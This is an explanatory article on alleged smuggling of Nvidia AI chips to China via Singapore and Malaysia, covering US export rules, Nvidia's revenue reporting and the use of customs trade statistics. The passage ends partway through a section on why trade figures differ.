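# Allegations of Nvidia chip smuggling to China through Southeast Asia, 2024–2025

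## US chip export rules and how servers reach their buyers

Nvidia, a US company, designs most of the chips that firms use to train and run large AI systems. Since 2022 the US government has required a licence to sell the most capable chips to China, arguing that they would strengthen China's military and its AI industry. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs these export controls. In 2024 and 2025 US officials, members of Congress and journalists alleged that Chinese firms were still getting the chips through intermediaries in Singapore and Malaysia and through shell companies. Some of the allegations have led to criminal charges, while others rest on trade figures, company accounts and unnamed sources.

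The allegations concern diversion, which means delivering a controlled item to a place, user or use other than the one declared or licensed. Transshipment, which means moving goods through a third country on the way to their destination, is common in the electronics trade and lawful unless it hides a forbidden destination. A customs entry for a server passing through Singapore is consistent with either lawful transshipment or diversion. To tell which, an investigator has to know what chip was inside, when the server moved, who declared the buyer and whose law applied.

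### Which chips, and from when

The government imposed the first restriction in a letter to Nvidia on 26 August 2022. With immediate effect, the company needed a licence to export its A100 chip and the forthcoming H100 to China, Hong Kong or Russia, according to a company filing quoted in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* (2022). On 7 October 2022, BIS issued a general rule restricting chips that exceeded limits on processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which chips in a cluster exchange data.

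Nvidia kept the processing power of its chips for China but cut their interconnect speed. According to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Nvidia builds redundant parts and electrical fuses into its chips so that it can switch off defective portions after manufacture. It blew certain fuses on the A100 to slow the interconnect to below the limit, and sold the result as the A800. The H800, the counterpart to the H100, took minor re-engineering. US officials had expected Nvidia to need years to produce a new chip for China.

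Both chips were legal to sell in China, and Chinese firms bought them in large numbers, though no exact count exists. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion of sales to China in the year to the end of October 2023, but that figure also includes chips with little use in AI. CSIS cites reporting by The Information, a technology news site, that the reduced chips performed almost as well as the originals, so there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling while they were on sale.

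BIS closed this route in October 2023 with a rule that dropped interconnect speed as a test and instead judged chips by total processing performance and performance density (processing performance relative to chip area). The new limits covered the A800 and H800. The rule took general effect on 17 November, but the government applied the chip limits to Nvidia immediately, on 23 October.

Nvidia then designed the H20, which has far less processing power than the H100 but a lot of fast memory. This makes it better suited to inference (running a finished model) than to training. The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, rated the chip 20% faster than the H100 at inference. In April 2025, IFP estimated that roughly a million H20s were already in China and that Chinese firms had ordered another 1.3 million, worth over $16 billion.

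On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in that quarter before the change and a further $2.5 billion that it could not ship. In August 2025 the government licensed some H20 sales to certain Chinese customers. President Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from these sales, as Daily Sabah's *AI bellwether Nvidia still rides strong but shares retreat* reported. By early 2026 Nvidia had taken in only about $60 million under the licences.

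The H100, H800 and H20 belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation of chips. Its successor, Blackwell, includes the GB200 and GB300, which the US bars from export to China without a licence. When the US granted licences for the H20, Nvidia still could not ship Blackwell chips to China, and the market research firm TrendForce noted the company's disappointment.

The H200 is a Hopper chip with more memory than the H100. Under a rule effective 15 January 2026, summarised by the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS reviews applications to sell it to China case by case instead of presuming refusal, as it did before. The Federal Register text requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The applicant must also list any remote users who are located in China or seven other places, or whose parent company is. In February 2026 the US government licensed small quantities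 for particular Chinese customers, but Nvidia later disclosed that it had so far earned nothing from those licences.

In its August and November 2026 results, Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China for the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). These forecasts cover Nvidia's own sales, not servers that third parties may have carried into China.

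Any claim about a particular chip in a Chinese data centre therefore needs a date. These are the periods in which Nvidia could sell each type to China without a licence:

| Chip | Sold to China without a licence |
|---|---|
| A100 | until 26 August 2022 |
| H100 | never |
| A800 | late 2022 to October 2023 |
| H800 | about March to October 2023 |
| H20 | early 2024 to 9 April 2025 |
| H200 | never |
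| Blackwell (GB200, GB300) | never |

### From the factory to the end user

For example, a cloud company in Malaysia might have bought a server with eight H100s in 2024. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, makes the H100 processors and packages them with memory chips. It records wafers, production lots and deliveries on Nvidia's account. Nobody declares an end user at this stage, because the processors do not yet have one.

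A contract manufacturer such as Foxconn mounts the eight processors on a board, tests it and logs the serial numbers. Nvidia sells the board to a server maker such as Dell or Super Micro, which builds Nvidia chips into computers and sells them. Nvidia's accounts record a billing location for the sale, which is the country to which it addresses the invoice, and a shipping destination, which is the country to which it delivers the goods. The two can differ. Nvidia said in a stock filing quoted by Fortune (2025) that products it bills to Singapore are "almost always shipped elsewhere".

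The server maker adds memory, network cards and a chassis, and gives the machine its own serial number, on which the warranty depends. It may sell to the cloud company directly or to a distributor. An end user first appears in the paperwork at this stage. The end user is the party declared to the seller or the authorities as the one that will hold and use the goods. The buyer names that party, usually in a signed statement, which the server maker files and should check. If the sale goes through a distributor, the server maker may hold a statement about a company it has never dealt with. Nvidia is further removed from the buyer and often depends on what the server maker passes on.

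When the server crosses a border, the exporter or its freight agent files a declaration listing the consignee, destination, value and HS code, the number customs offices use to classify and count traded goods. Customs offices in both countries keep these records, so analysts can compare one country's recorded exports with its partner's recorded imports of the same goods, a technique known as mirror statistics. But the codes are broad, so a server full of H100s can have the same code as servers that contain no controlled chips.

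Finally, the cloud company installs the server in its own data centre or in rented space. The building's operator has records of racks, power and visitors, and the cloud company has maintenance logs and customer contracts. These are the only records in the supply chain that come from the place where the server runs, and private companies hold them.

The weak point is the buyer's statement of who will use the servers. If a buyer gives a false end user, the server maker copies the name into its files, the freight agent copies it into the export declaration, and Nvidia may also receive it. The documents then match because they all rely on the buyer's statement. Officials can check that statement with a post-shipment verification, a visit to confirm that exported goods are where, and with whom, the exporter said they would be.

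### Whose law applies

US export law can apply to a server built in Taiwan and delivered to Malaysia, even if the server never enters the United States. BIS's foreign direct product rules cover certain goods made abroad with American technology or equipment, and the October 2022 rule extended them to advanced chips (Wilson Sonsini, *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls*, 2022). The law also covers re-export from one foreign country to another and transfer within a country. A Malaysian reseller that sends H100s to Shenzhen needs a US licence, even if it bought them from another Malaysian firm.

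Until November 2026, a seller could generally ship an H100 server to a Singaporean or Malaysian company without a licence, provided the company had no Chinese parent. Most of the disputed sales therefore involved no licence application that the US Bureau of Industry and Security could have used to check the declared end user.

US export rules apply abroad but are harder to enforce there. US prosecutors can charge people overseas, but cannot try them unless they are brought before a US court. BIS can put a foreign company on the Entity List, which means suppliers need a licence to send it US-controlled items. Foreign police are not obliged to act on either a charge or a listing.

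Singapore's government has said that it enforces the export controls of the United Nations and of multilateral regimes, but has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral controls. It does punish fraud committed in Singapore, including lying to a supplier about who will use the goods, and its prosecutors charged three men on that basis in February 2025. In such a case, prosecutors must show that someone deceived the supplier, but they don't have to show that any chips reached China. Malaysia has gone further towards the US position. Since July 2025 it has required a permit for the export, transshipment or transit of advanced AI chips of US origin.

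### Lawful facts that resemble smuggling

A Chinese company can have a large stock of Nvidia chips without having broken any rule. IFP notes that the H800 was on the market for nearly seven months before the US blocked it, and buyers did not have to return their chips. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, has said that it trained the preceding model, V3, on H800s. If so, it could well have bought them lawfully. The million or so H20s could well have been lawful purchases too. However, a separate rule forbids exporting such chips to China for use in a "supercomputer", a cluster above a set size. IFP argued that Tencent, one of the large buyers, had very likely broken this rule. IFP inferred this from the size of a model Tencent had trained and had no inventory of Tencent's machines.

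An H100 in Hong Kong was not always suspicious, because the US government allowed Nvidia to keep handling A100s and H100s through a logistics centre there until September 2023. Nvidia used the centre to fill orders for customers elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* quotes the permission. Shipping records from that period would show barred chips entering Chinese territory with US approval.

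Purchases by Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries are harder to classify. The October 2023 rule required a licence to sell controlled chips anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the new rule. Many Chinese firms took this to mean that their units in Singapore and Malaysia could buy freely. Industry estimates cited by Reuters, and repeated in Asia Times, suggest that hundreds of thousands of barred chips may have gone to such subsidiaries.

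A year later BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, stated that the licence requirement covers these subsidiaries wherever they are and dates from 17 November 2023. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, replied that BIS's non-enforcement had potentially allowed Chinese companies to buy Blackwell chips legally. The text of the 2023 rule seems to support BIS, and CSIS had read it the same way in early 2025, before the dispute began. But a buyer in late 2025 could reasonably have been unsure. BIS also said it would not make data centres already running the chips switch them off. A Blackwell server in a Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia is poor evidence of smuggling, whatever its licensing status, because the owner may have bought it openly under its own name.

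Remote access is the use of chips in another country's data centre over the internet, without importing them. A Chinese firm that trains a model on rented servers in Malaysia gets much of the benefit of owning them, and for years US export controls did not generally prevent this. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. But in May 2025 BIS warned that a licence might be necessary if the computing would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

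The general position changed on 19 November 2026 with a new rule that BIS (2026) presented as a way to bring remote access closer to the controls on physical shipment. The rule requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips when the party doing so knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of each operation. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. Linked data centres count together towards it.

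The same rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. In early December 2026, therefore, renting Nvidia chips in Malaysia still did not by itself make a Chinese company party to a violation. The legal standing of older arrangements is less settled than the 2009 and 2014 opinions suggest, because the new rule also contains assertions about earlier remote-access deployments that Morrison Foerster calls "contestable".

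### The main allegations by date

- January 2024: Reuters reported, from public tender documents, that Chinese military bodies, state research institutes and universities had bought small numbers of barred Nvidia chips.
- December 2024: The Information reported that the Commerce Department had asked Nvidia how its chips were reaching China, and that Nvidia had asked Dell and Super Micro to carry out spot checks on customers in Southeast Asia.
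- Early 2025: SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor consulting firm, cited anonymous industry sources for a claim that DeepSeek and its parent company had at least 10,000 H100s, as CSIS relates.
- February 2025: Singapore charged three men with fraud over the supply of servers.
- April 2025: The US House select committee on China published a report on DeepSeek and asked Nvidia for details of its sales in China and Southeast Asia.
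- August 2025: US prosecutors charged two people in California with sending Nvidia chips to China without licences, by way of freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia.
- October 2025: The New York Times reported that the Commerce Department was investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought nearly $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips. According to Asia Times, officials were examining whether some had gone on to China.
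- November 2026: Megaspeed was still under suspicion of diversion, according to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, and the new BIS rule named Singapore and Malaysia among five countries with "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion".

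## Nvidia's Singapore revenue

Suspicion of Singapore grew out of Nvidia's published accounts, which until late 2025 broke down revenue by billing location (where the company sends the invoice). In the three months to 27 October 2024, Nvidia billed $7.7 billion, or 22% of its $35.1 billion in sales, to customers in Singapore, a city-state of about six million people. Only the United States had a larger share, while China and Taiwan had about 15% each.

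The line had also grown quickly. Nvidia's financial year ends in late January, so its fiscal 2025 is roughly the calendar year 2024.

| Period | Billed to Singapore | Total revenue | Singapore's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 | $2.3 billion | $27.0 billion | 8% |
| Fiscal 2024 | $6.8 billion | $60.9 billion | 11% |
| Fiscal 2025 | $23.7 billion | $130.5 billion | 18% |
| Quarter to October 2024 | $7.7 billion | $35.1 billion | 22% |
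| Quarter to January 2025 | $6.3 billion | $39.3 billion | 16% |
| Quarter to July 2025 | $10.2 billion | $46.7 billion | 22% |

Nvidia's revenue billed to Singapore rose tenfold between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2025, while its total revenue rose less than fivefold. The growth followed the first US restrictions of 2022, and some observers found the timing suspicious well before Congress became interested. *Random Memories from When Nvidia and Singapore Were in a Relationship*, by the pseudonymous blogger kakashiii111, collects posts on the subject that start in December 2023. But US cloud companies were multiplying their orders in the same years, so their invoices could also explain the growth.

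Nvidia stated in a note to its October 2024 figures that most shipments associated with Singapore revenue went elsewhere and that shipments to Singapore were "insignificant". The company had included the same note in its filing for the July 2024 quarter, so it did not write the note in response to the accusation. In its February 2025 annual report, Nvidia stated that shipments to Singapore were less than 2% of fiscal 2025 revenue, or less than $2.6 billion.

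### The House letter of January 2025

On 29 January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1, the leaders of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) wrote to Michael Waltz, President Trump's national security adviser. The letter came from John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat. Most of it was about other matters. They asked Waltz to consider controls on the H20 chip, which the government restricted in April, and a ban on federal agencies acquiring AI systems based on Chinese models.

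Their third request was for stronger controls on shipments through countries with a high risk of diversion. They cited Singapore as an example, writing that it accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue even though Nvidia itself had revealed that most of the shipments went to users elsewhere. They wanted strict licensing requirements for countries like Singapore unless those countries were willing to crack down on transshipment to China.

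Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi therefore treated Nvidia's note as a reason for suspicion, although Nvidia had offered it as an explanation. The note is consistent with both readings, because chips that do not go to Singapore may go to the United States or to China. The two lawmakers did not identify a shipment, a buyer or a type of chip, and they did not claim that the goods had gone to China, though some press coverage did. India West (2025), for example, reported that the lawmakers had noted that much of the revenue was linked to shipments ultimately destined for China.

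Nvidia responded the same day. A spokesperson quoted by The Star (2025), a Malaysian newspaper, said that the Singapore revenue "does not indicate diversion to China" and that the company's filings list "bill to" rather than "ship to" locations. The spokesperson added that many customers used business entities in Singapore to buy products destined for the United States and the West.

### Singapore's reply

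Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry at first relied on Nvidia's account. Its *Press statement on whether DeepSeek gained access to US export-controlled chips*, dated 1 February 2025, repeated Nvidia's note, the company's explanation about Western customers and the company's view that there was no reason to believe DeepSeek had obtained controlled products from Singapore. The statement contained no government figures.

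Tan See Leng, the second minister for trade and industry, told Parliament on 18 February that officials' checks so far put physical deliveries to Singapore of products sold by Nvidia at less than 1% of the company's revenue (*Oral reply to PQs on Singapore's approach to export controls*, 2025). He said the main users were major enterprises and the Singapore government. Tan said "we understand" that the rest of the revenue billed to Singapore involved no physical shipments into the country. At the time, Washington was looking into whether DeepSeek had been getting chips through Singapore, as Heijmans (2025) reported for Bloomberg.

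According to the ministry's *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng* (2025), answers to further questions the same day clarified that the figure covered only the quarter in which Singapore's share of billing was 22%. The figure is a percentage of Nvidia's worldwide revenue, so the upper limit for that quarter is about $350 million, or just under 5% of the amount billed to Singapore. This is compatible with Nvidia's limit of 2% for the full year.

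Jamus Lim, an opposition member, attributed the gap between billing and deliveries to legitimate accounting practices, but said that such a large headline figure invited the kind of reaction Singapore was now facing. He asked whether facilitating transshipment was in the national interest. Vivian Balakrishnan, the foreign minister, replied that the figures were not unusual for a country whose trade is three times its GDP. He said the real question was whether companies were using Singapore to evade other countries' export controls. Tan's percentage measures how much arrived in Singapore, not whether any of it went on to a forbidden buyer. The government's position had not changed by November 2026, when *Nvidia's CEO probe and Singapore ties* (Chee, 2026) reported the authorities' view that firms must not use Singapore to dodge export controls.

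### Why multinationals invoice through Singapore

Tan told Parliament that global companies commonly centralise billing in a hub, wherever the goods are going. For example, an American cloud company might have a subsidiary in Singapore that buys hardware for all its data centres. Nvidia would invoice the subsidiary but send the chips to a factory in Taiwan, which would build them into servers and ship those to Texas. Nvidia would then record the sale as Singapore revenue, even though the chips never entered the country. Nvidia has not explained why its customers chose Singapore. Wccftech, a technology news site, suggests tax efficiency, logistics and regulatory strategy.

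On Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* in May 2025, chief financial officer Colette Kress said that orders from US-based customers accounted for more than 99% of the H100, H200 and Blackwell data-centre computing revenue billed to Singapore. Nvidia repeated the claim for "controlled" data-centre computing products in its filing for the July 2025 quarter. Wccftech concluded that there was no possibility of AI chips going from Singapore to China.

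That conclusion goes too far. In its filings, Nvidia uses "customer" for the party it invoices and "end customer" for the party further down the chain. Dell and Super Micro are US companies, so under these definitions a chip that Dell ordered through a Singapore office would count as an American order even if Dell then sold the finished server to a reseller in Singapore. If nearly all of the $10.2 billion billed to Singapore in the July 2025 quarter was for controlled chips, the remaining share of just under 1% would still be about $100 million.

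### The change to headquarters location

In its filing for the quarter to 26 October 2025, Nvidia stopped reporting revenue by billing location and began sorting it by the location of each customer's headquarters. Singapore no longer had a line of its own. The company explained that billing locations often reflected centralised invoicing and that headquarters gave a better picture of where its revenue came from. It also recalculated earlier periods, which makes it possible to compare the two methods for the same sales. These are the results for fiscal 2025, with the headquarters figures from the next annual report by Nvidia:

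| Location | By billing location | By customer headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $61.3 billion | $77.5 billion |
| China, including Hong Kong | $17.1 billion | $25.0 billion |
| Taiwan | $20.6 billion | $23.6 billion |
| Singapore | $23.7 billion | within "Other" |
| Other | $7.9 billion | $4.4 billion |

Companies based outside the United States, China and Taiwan bought only $4.4 billion of Nvidia's products in total. Even if Nvidia had billed all of that to Singapore, at least $19.3 billion of its $23.7 billion in Singapore revenue must have come from American, Chinese or Taiwanese companies. This is good evidence that most of the Singapore revenue came from foreign companies that were invoiced there, as Nvidia and the Singapore government had said.

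Not all of these groups were Western, however. Chinese companies bought $7.9 billion more than Nvidia billed to China and Hong Kong, so Nvidia must have invoiced at least that much of their purchases to other countries. Some of it was probably invoiced to Singapore, though Nvidia has not published a breakdown showing how much. The purchases may well have been lawful, because Chinese companies could buy H20s without a licence throughout fiscal 2025 and many of Nvidia's gaming and networking products were not restricted. In June 2025 kakashiii111 had guessed from a jump in Nvidia's reported Singapore revenue that Chinese companies' Singapore subsidiaries had bought at least $1 billion of H20s in the previous quarter. The guess was based on little more than a trend, but the recalculated figures make it more plausible.

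The same blogger called the change of method an "accounting trick" that made inconvenient exports disappear. Nvidia made the change a month after The New York Times reported the investigation of Megaspeed. In *Nvidia abruptly changed how it reported revenue in Singapore last year*, Rogelberg (2026) quoted a financial audit expert who found the timing "curious" and expected people to raise questions even if there was an innocent explanation.

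The new method, however, increased the revenue that Nvidia attributed to China. For the October 2024 quarter, the figure rose by half, from $5.4 billion to $8.1 billion, which would be unexpected if Nvidia were trying to hide sales to Chinese buyers. The new table is also closer than the old one to the legal test for Nvidia's direct sales, because the US licence requirement, like the new method, takes into account where a buyer has its headquarters.

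This breakdown does not track resales either. If a Singaporean cloud company buys its servers from a Taiwanese manufacturer, Nvidia counts the revenue under Taiwan. Nvidia estimated that 76% of its fiscal 2026 data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers was for end customers in the United States and Europe. The other 24%, about $10 billion at most, was for end customers elsewhere, whom the company did not list by country.

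Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave a different account of the change at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026. According to IANS's *US Senator seeks 'complete accounting' of Nvidia chips shipped to Southeast Asia* (2026), Huang said it was more helpful for shareholders to understand where the chips "were being shipped to". The table does not give shipping locations, and Nvidia states in the same filing that they may differ from the headquarters locations. John Reed Stark, a former Securities and Exchange Commission lawyer, made this objection in EconoTimes' *Former SEC Lawyer Challenges Huang Over Nvidia's Singapore Filing* (2026). Huang also disputed Singapore's 22% share, but Nvidia's filings give that share, by billing location, for the October 2024 and July 2025 quarters.

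Slashdot's *Nvidia Stopped Disclosing Singapore Sales As Revenues Hit $104 Billion* (November 2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, puts the external revenue of Nvidia's Singapore business at $104 billion in 2025, up 72%. That implies about $60 billion for the previous year, two and a half times what Nvidia billed to customers in Singapore in fiscal 2025, so the two figures must measure different things. The $104 billion is most likely what Nvidia's Singapore subsidiary sold to customers around the world, in which case it doesn't show where the chips went.

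### How much diversion the figures could hide

The servers in the Singapore fraud case were reported to be worth US$390 million, about 0.3% of Nvidia's fiscal 2025 revenue. If Nvidia had billed that whole amount to Singapore that year, removing it would lower Singapore's share of revenue from 18.1% to 17.9%. That difference would be undetectable in a share that fell from 22% to 16% between one quarter and the next. If a server maker had bought the chips through an office in Taiwan or the United States, the sale would not have counted as Singapore revenue at all. Singapore's share would look much the same with or without smuggling on this scale, so the 22% figure cited by the House committee is weak evidence of diversion.

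Tan's figure is weak evidence against it. A limit of 1% leaves room for up to $350 million of goods in three months, and Tan said only that the products were "mainly" in use in Singapore. It is also unclear what officials counted as a delivery. When Nvidia sells chips to a server maker in Taiwan, it delivers them to Taiwan, though the server maker may then ship the finished server to a reseller in Singapore, who sends it on to Malaysia. Tan did not explain whether "products sold by Nvidia" included servers that other companies had built and sold. If it did not, restricted servers could have passed through Singapore without adding to the 1%.

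Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, asked Huang at the December hearing for "a complete accounting" of revenue from Singapore, Malaysia and other Southeast Asian countries and of the chips sold or shipped there. Huang agreed to provide it. Shipping records would be more useful to the committee than either revenue table, because they would show where Nvidia sent its products. But for chips sent to a server maker, those records may end at the factory, and the committee would need files from server makers and distributors to trace the machines further.

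## Malaysia's imports and the limits of customs statistics

Taiwanese factories build many of the servers that contain Nvidia's chips, and Taiwan publishes monthly figures for its computer exports to each country. These figures track goods across a border, unlike Nvidia's revenue figures, which are based on billing location. In spring 2025 exports to Malaysia rose steeply, and some observers suspected that Chinese buyers had found a new route for getting the chips.

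On 15 April, Lennart Heim, who researches AI and computing power, drew attention to figures for Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reported that these exports were worth $1.87 billion in March 2025, against $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. In May, TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) put Malaysia's imports of graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip in question, at $6.45 billion for January to April, more than the $4.88 billion for all of 2024. TrendForce took its figures from a Taiwanese news site, which had taken them from a post by kakashiii111, the blogger who also wrote about Nvidia's Singapore revenue. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* gave the same four-month total.

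All these reports trace back to Taiwanese government data, but they disagree about March 2025:

| Source | Exports to Malaysia in March 2025 | Reported growth |
|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware, April | $1.87 billion | 366% since March 2024 |
| Tom's Hardware, May | $1.96 billion | about 3,400% since March 2023 |
| TrendForce, May | $2.40 billion | 1,390% since March 2024 |

The figures most likely differ because they cover different customs codes. The gap between the highest and lowest is about $530 million, more than the reported value of all the servers in the Singapore fraud case.

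Malaysia publishes its own statistics on the same trade. The figures below, in billions of ringgit (RM), come from the Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Malaysia External Trade Statistics Bulletin, April 2025* (2025) and *Malaysia External Trade Statistics Bulletin, December 2025* (2026). A billion ringgit was worth a little over $230 million in 2025.

| | April 2024 | April 2025 | Full year 2024 | Full year 2025 |
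|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imports from Taiwan | 6.7 | 13.6 | 109.1 | 145.1 |
| Imports from the United States | 8.7 | 18.5 | 126.3 | 134.4 |
| Re-exports to all countries | 23.0 | 33.5 | 293 | 366 |
| Exports to China | 14.1 | 14.4 | 187.8 | 188.9 |
| Exports to Hong Kong | 7.5 | 7.3 | 88.8 | 96.2 |

These totals cover all goods, so only part of the increase was in servers. But Malaysia's imports of capital goods, which include data-centre equipment, also more than doubled in April 2025. A great many AI servers almost certainly went to Malaysia, but it is disputed whether they stayed there.

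### Smuggling route or building boom

TrendForce asked whether the volume meant that Malaysia was becoming a transshipment hub for Nvidia chips. It said Malaysia's imports from February to April equalled 13% of the $43 billion that Nvidia expected to earn in the quarter. This comparison overstates Malaysia's share, because the price of a server also covers memory, a chassis and the server maker's margin. Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia rose sharply in December 2023, shortly after the US tightened its chip rules, and Tom's Hardware saw the timing as a possible sign of rerouting.

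Another plausible explanation for that timing is that Chinese firms could no longer install the chips at home and so had a reason to use data centres in Malaysia. Tom's Hardware cited media reports that the main customers of Malaysian cloud data centres were Chinese, and concluded that at least some of the machines had stayed in Malaysia.

Malaysia's current-account surplus shrank from RM16.7 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to RM0.3 billion in the second, according to The Star's *Growth still steady, says BNM governor* (2025). VietnamPlus reported that the central bank's governor, Abdul Rasheed Ghaffour, attributed the rise in imports mainly to building and upgrading data centres, some of which had begun to serve overseas clients. A shrinking surplus fits this account, since operators have to buy equipment before a data centre can earn anything from abroad. But an imported server smuggled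 out undeclared would reduce the recorded surplus in the same way.

Companies were building many data centres in Malaysia. TrendForce listed a third Malaysian data centre for Alibaba's cloud business, three for Microsoft as part of a $2.2 billion investment, and a 275-acre site under development by the Malaysian conglomerate YTL. Taiwan's exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam also all set first-half records in 2025, and a report covered by Taipei Times (2025) attributed this to AI demand and to manufacturers leaving China.

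Heim suggested two other explanations. Buyers might have rushed to import chips before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect on 15 May, or firms might have processed the goods in Malaysia before sending them elsewhere. If the rush was the main cause, imports should have fallen afterwards. Malaysia's imports from Taiwan averaged RM12.2 billion a month from January to April and RM12.0 billion a month for the rest of the year. This counts somewhat against a rush, although the totals include many other goods.

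Malaysia's export figures give some support to the processing explanation. In April 2025, exports to the United States rose 46% from a year earlier, while exports to Taiwan rose 45% and those to Mexico 145%. Electrical and electronic products accounted for most of the increase in exports to the United States. Some of the imported hardware may therefore have gone to American data centres rather than staying in Malaysia or going to China.

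### Choosing the customs codes

An analyst looking for diversion in customs data must first decide which codes to count. The HS system puts all computers under heading 8471 and computer parts under 8473. Nvidia classifies its AI servers under the narrower code 8471.50 and its accelerator cards under 8473.30, according to Tom's Hardware, which could get Taiwanese data only for the broad headings. Data at that level combine cheap laptops with servers that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Heim examined a narrower code, beginning 84718, and described the pattern as consistent with AI chips. Nvidia doesn't use that code for either product, so exporters may be classifying similar hardware differently.

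Quantities can help identify goods where a customs office publishes them. If a shipment of 1,000 computers has an average value of $300,000, it cannot consist of laptops. But a high average value would not distinguish an H100 server from one with H20s, which were legal to sell to China until April 2025. An analyst can show that expensive servers went to Malaysia but still needs other records to identify the chips.

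### Comparing the two sides of the border

The next step is to look at mirror statistics, which economists have used to study tax evasion. Fisman and Wei (2003), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, took 1,663 products that Hong Kong exported to China in 1998 and calculated an "evasion gap" for each:

gap = log(exports reported by Hong Kong) − log(imports reported by China)

If both sides recorded everything correctly, the gap would be zero. Fisman and Wei found that evasion rose by about 3% for each extra percentage point of Chinese tax. Ordinary recording errors shouldn't grow with the tax rate, so the pattern is good evidence that importers were cheating.

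They also found that importers declared heavily taxed goods as similar goods with a lower tax. In 1996, the average gap within furniture categories was 64% higher for the types with the highest tax than for those with the lowest. China introduced a uniform furniture rate in 1997, and the difference fell to about 3%.

The size of the gap is much less informative than the pattern. The average gap in the study was negative, meaning that China recorded more imports from Hong Kong than Hong Kong recorded as direct exports to China, so an analyst who looked only at the average would have found no evasion. Fisman and Wei attributed the negative average to Chinese customs wrongly counting some goods that passed through Hong Kong as Hong Kong's own.

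Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei (2005), in *Offshoring Tariff Evasion*, found that the share of goods reaching China through Hong Kong was larger for products with higher Chinese tariffs, even though the detour brought no legal tax advantage. Heavy use of a trading hub can therefore itself be a sign of evasion, if it rises with the incentive to cheat.

These studies are hard to repeat for AI chips. Fisman and Wei could compare many products with different tax rates, whereas the chip controls affect only a handful of customs codes, each of which also contains uncontrolled goods. If an analyst compared codes that contain AI hardware with codes that do not, before and after October 2023, much of any difference would come from the rise in worldwide demand for AI hardware over the same period.

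Research on sanctions against Russia is a closer parallel. *The Eurasian Roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2025) examines European exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Some of the goods reached Russia through traders in those countries. Others were supposed to cross Russia on their way to these countries but never arrived, so they appear in the exporting country's customs data but not in the destination's. These missing goods made up about half of the additional exports from the EU and the UK to the three countries in 2022 and 2023.

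Together the two methods offset less than 10% of the sanctions' impact, but they replaced more than half of the lost trade for many products. Total trade figures can therefore hide heavy evasion in a few goods, and advanced chips could be one of them.

Smuggling through Malaysia does not necessarily create a gap of this kind. If a server enters Malaysia openly, Taiwan records an export, Malaysia records an import, and the figures agree. The deception happens when the server leaves Malaysia. To detect it, an analyst would have to compare Malaysia's exports to China with China's imports from Malaysia. But China in principle attributes indirect imports to the country they originally came from, so it could count a Taiwanese server that arrived through Malaysia as an import from Taiwan.

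### Why the figures differ without smuggling

Taiwan's exports to Malaysia rose by 89.6% in 2025, according to ING's *Taiwan's 2025 trade surplus nearly doubles amid AI-driven demand* (2026), but Malaysia's imports from Taiwan rose by only 33% in ringgit, or roughly 40% in dollars. By analogy with the Russian case, some goods that left Taiwan for Malaysia may never have arrived. Several innocent explanations are also possible, and most follow from rules in the Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Explanatory Notes* (edition from about 2013).

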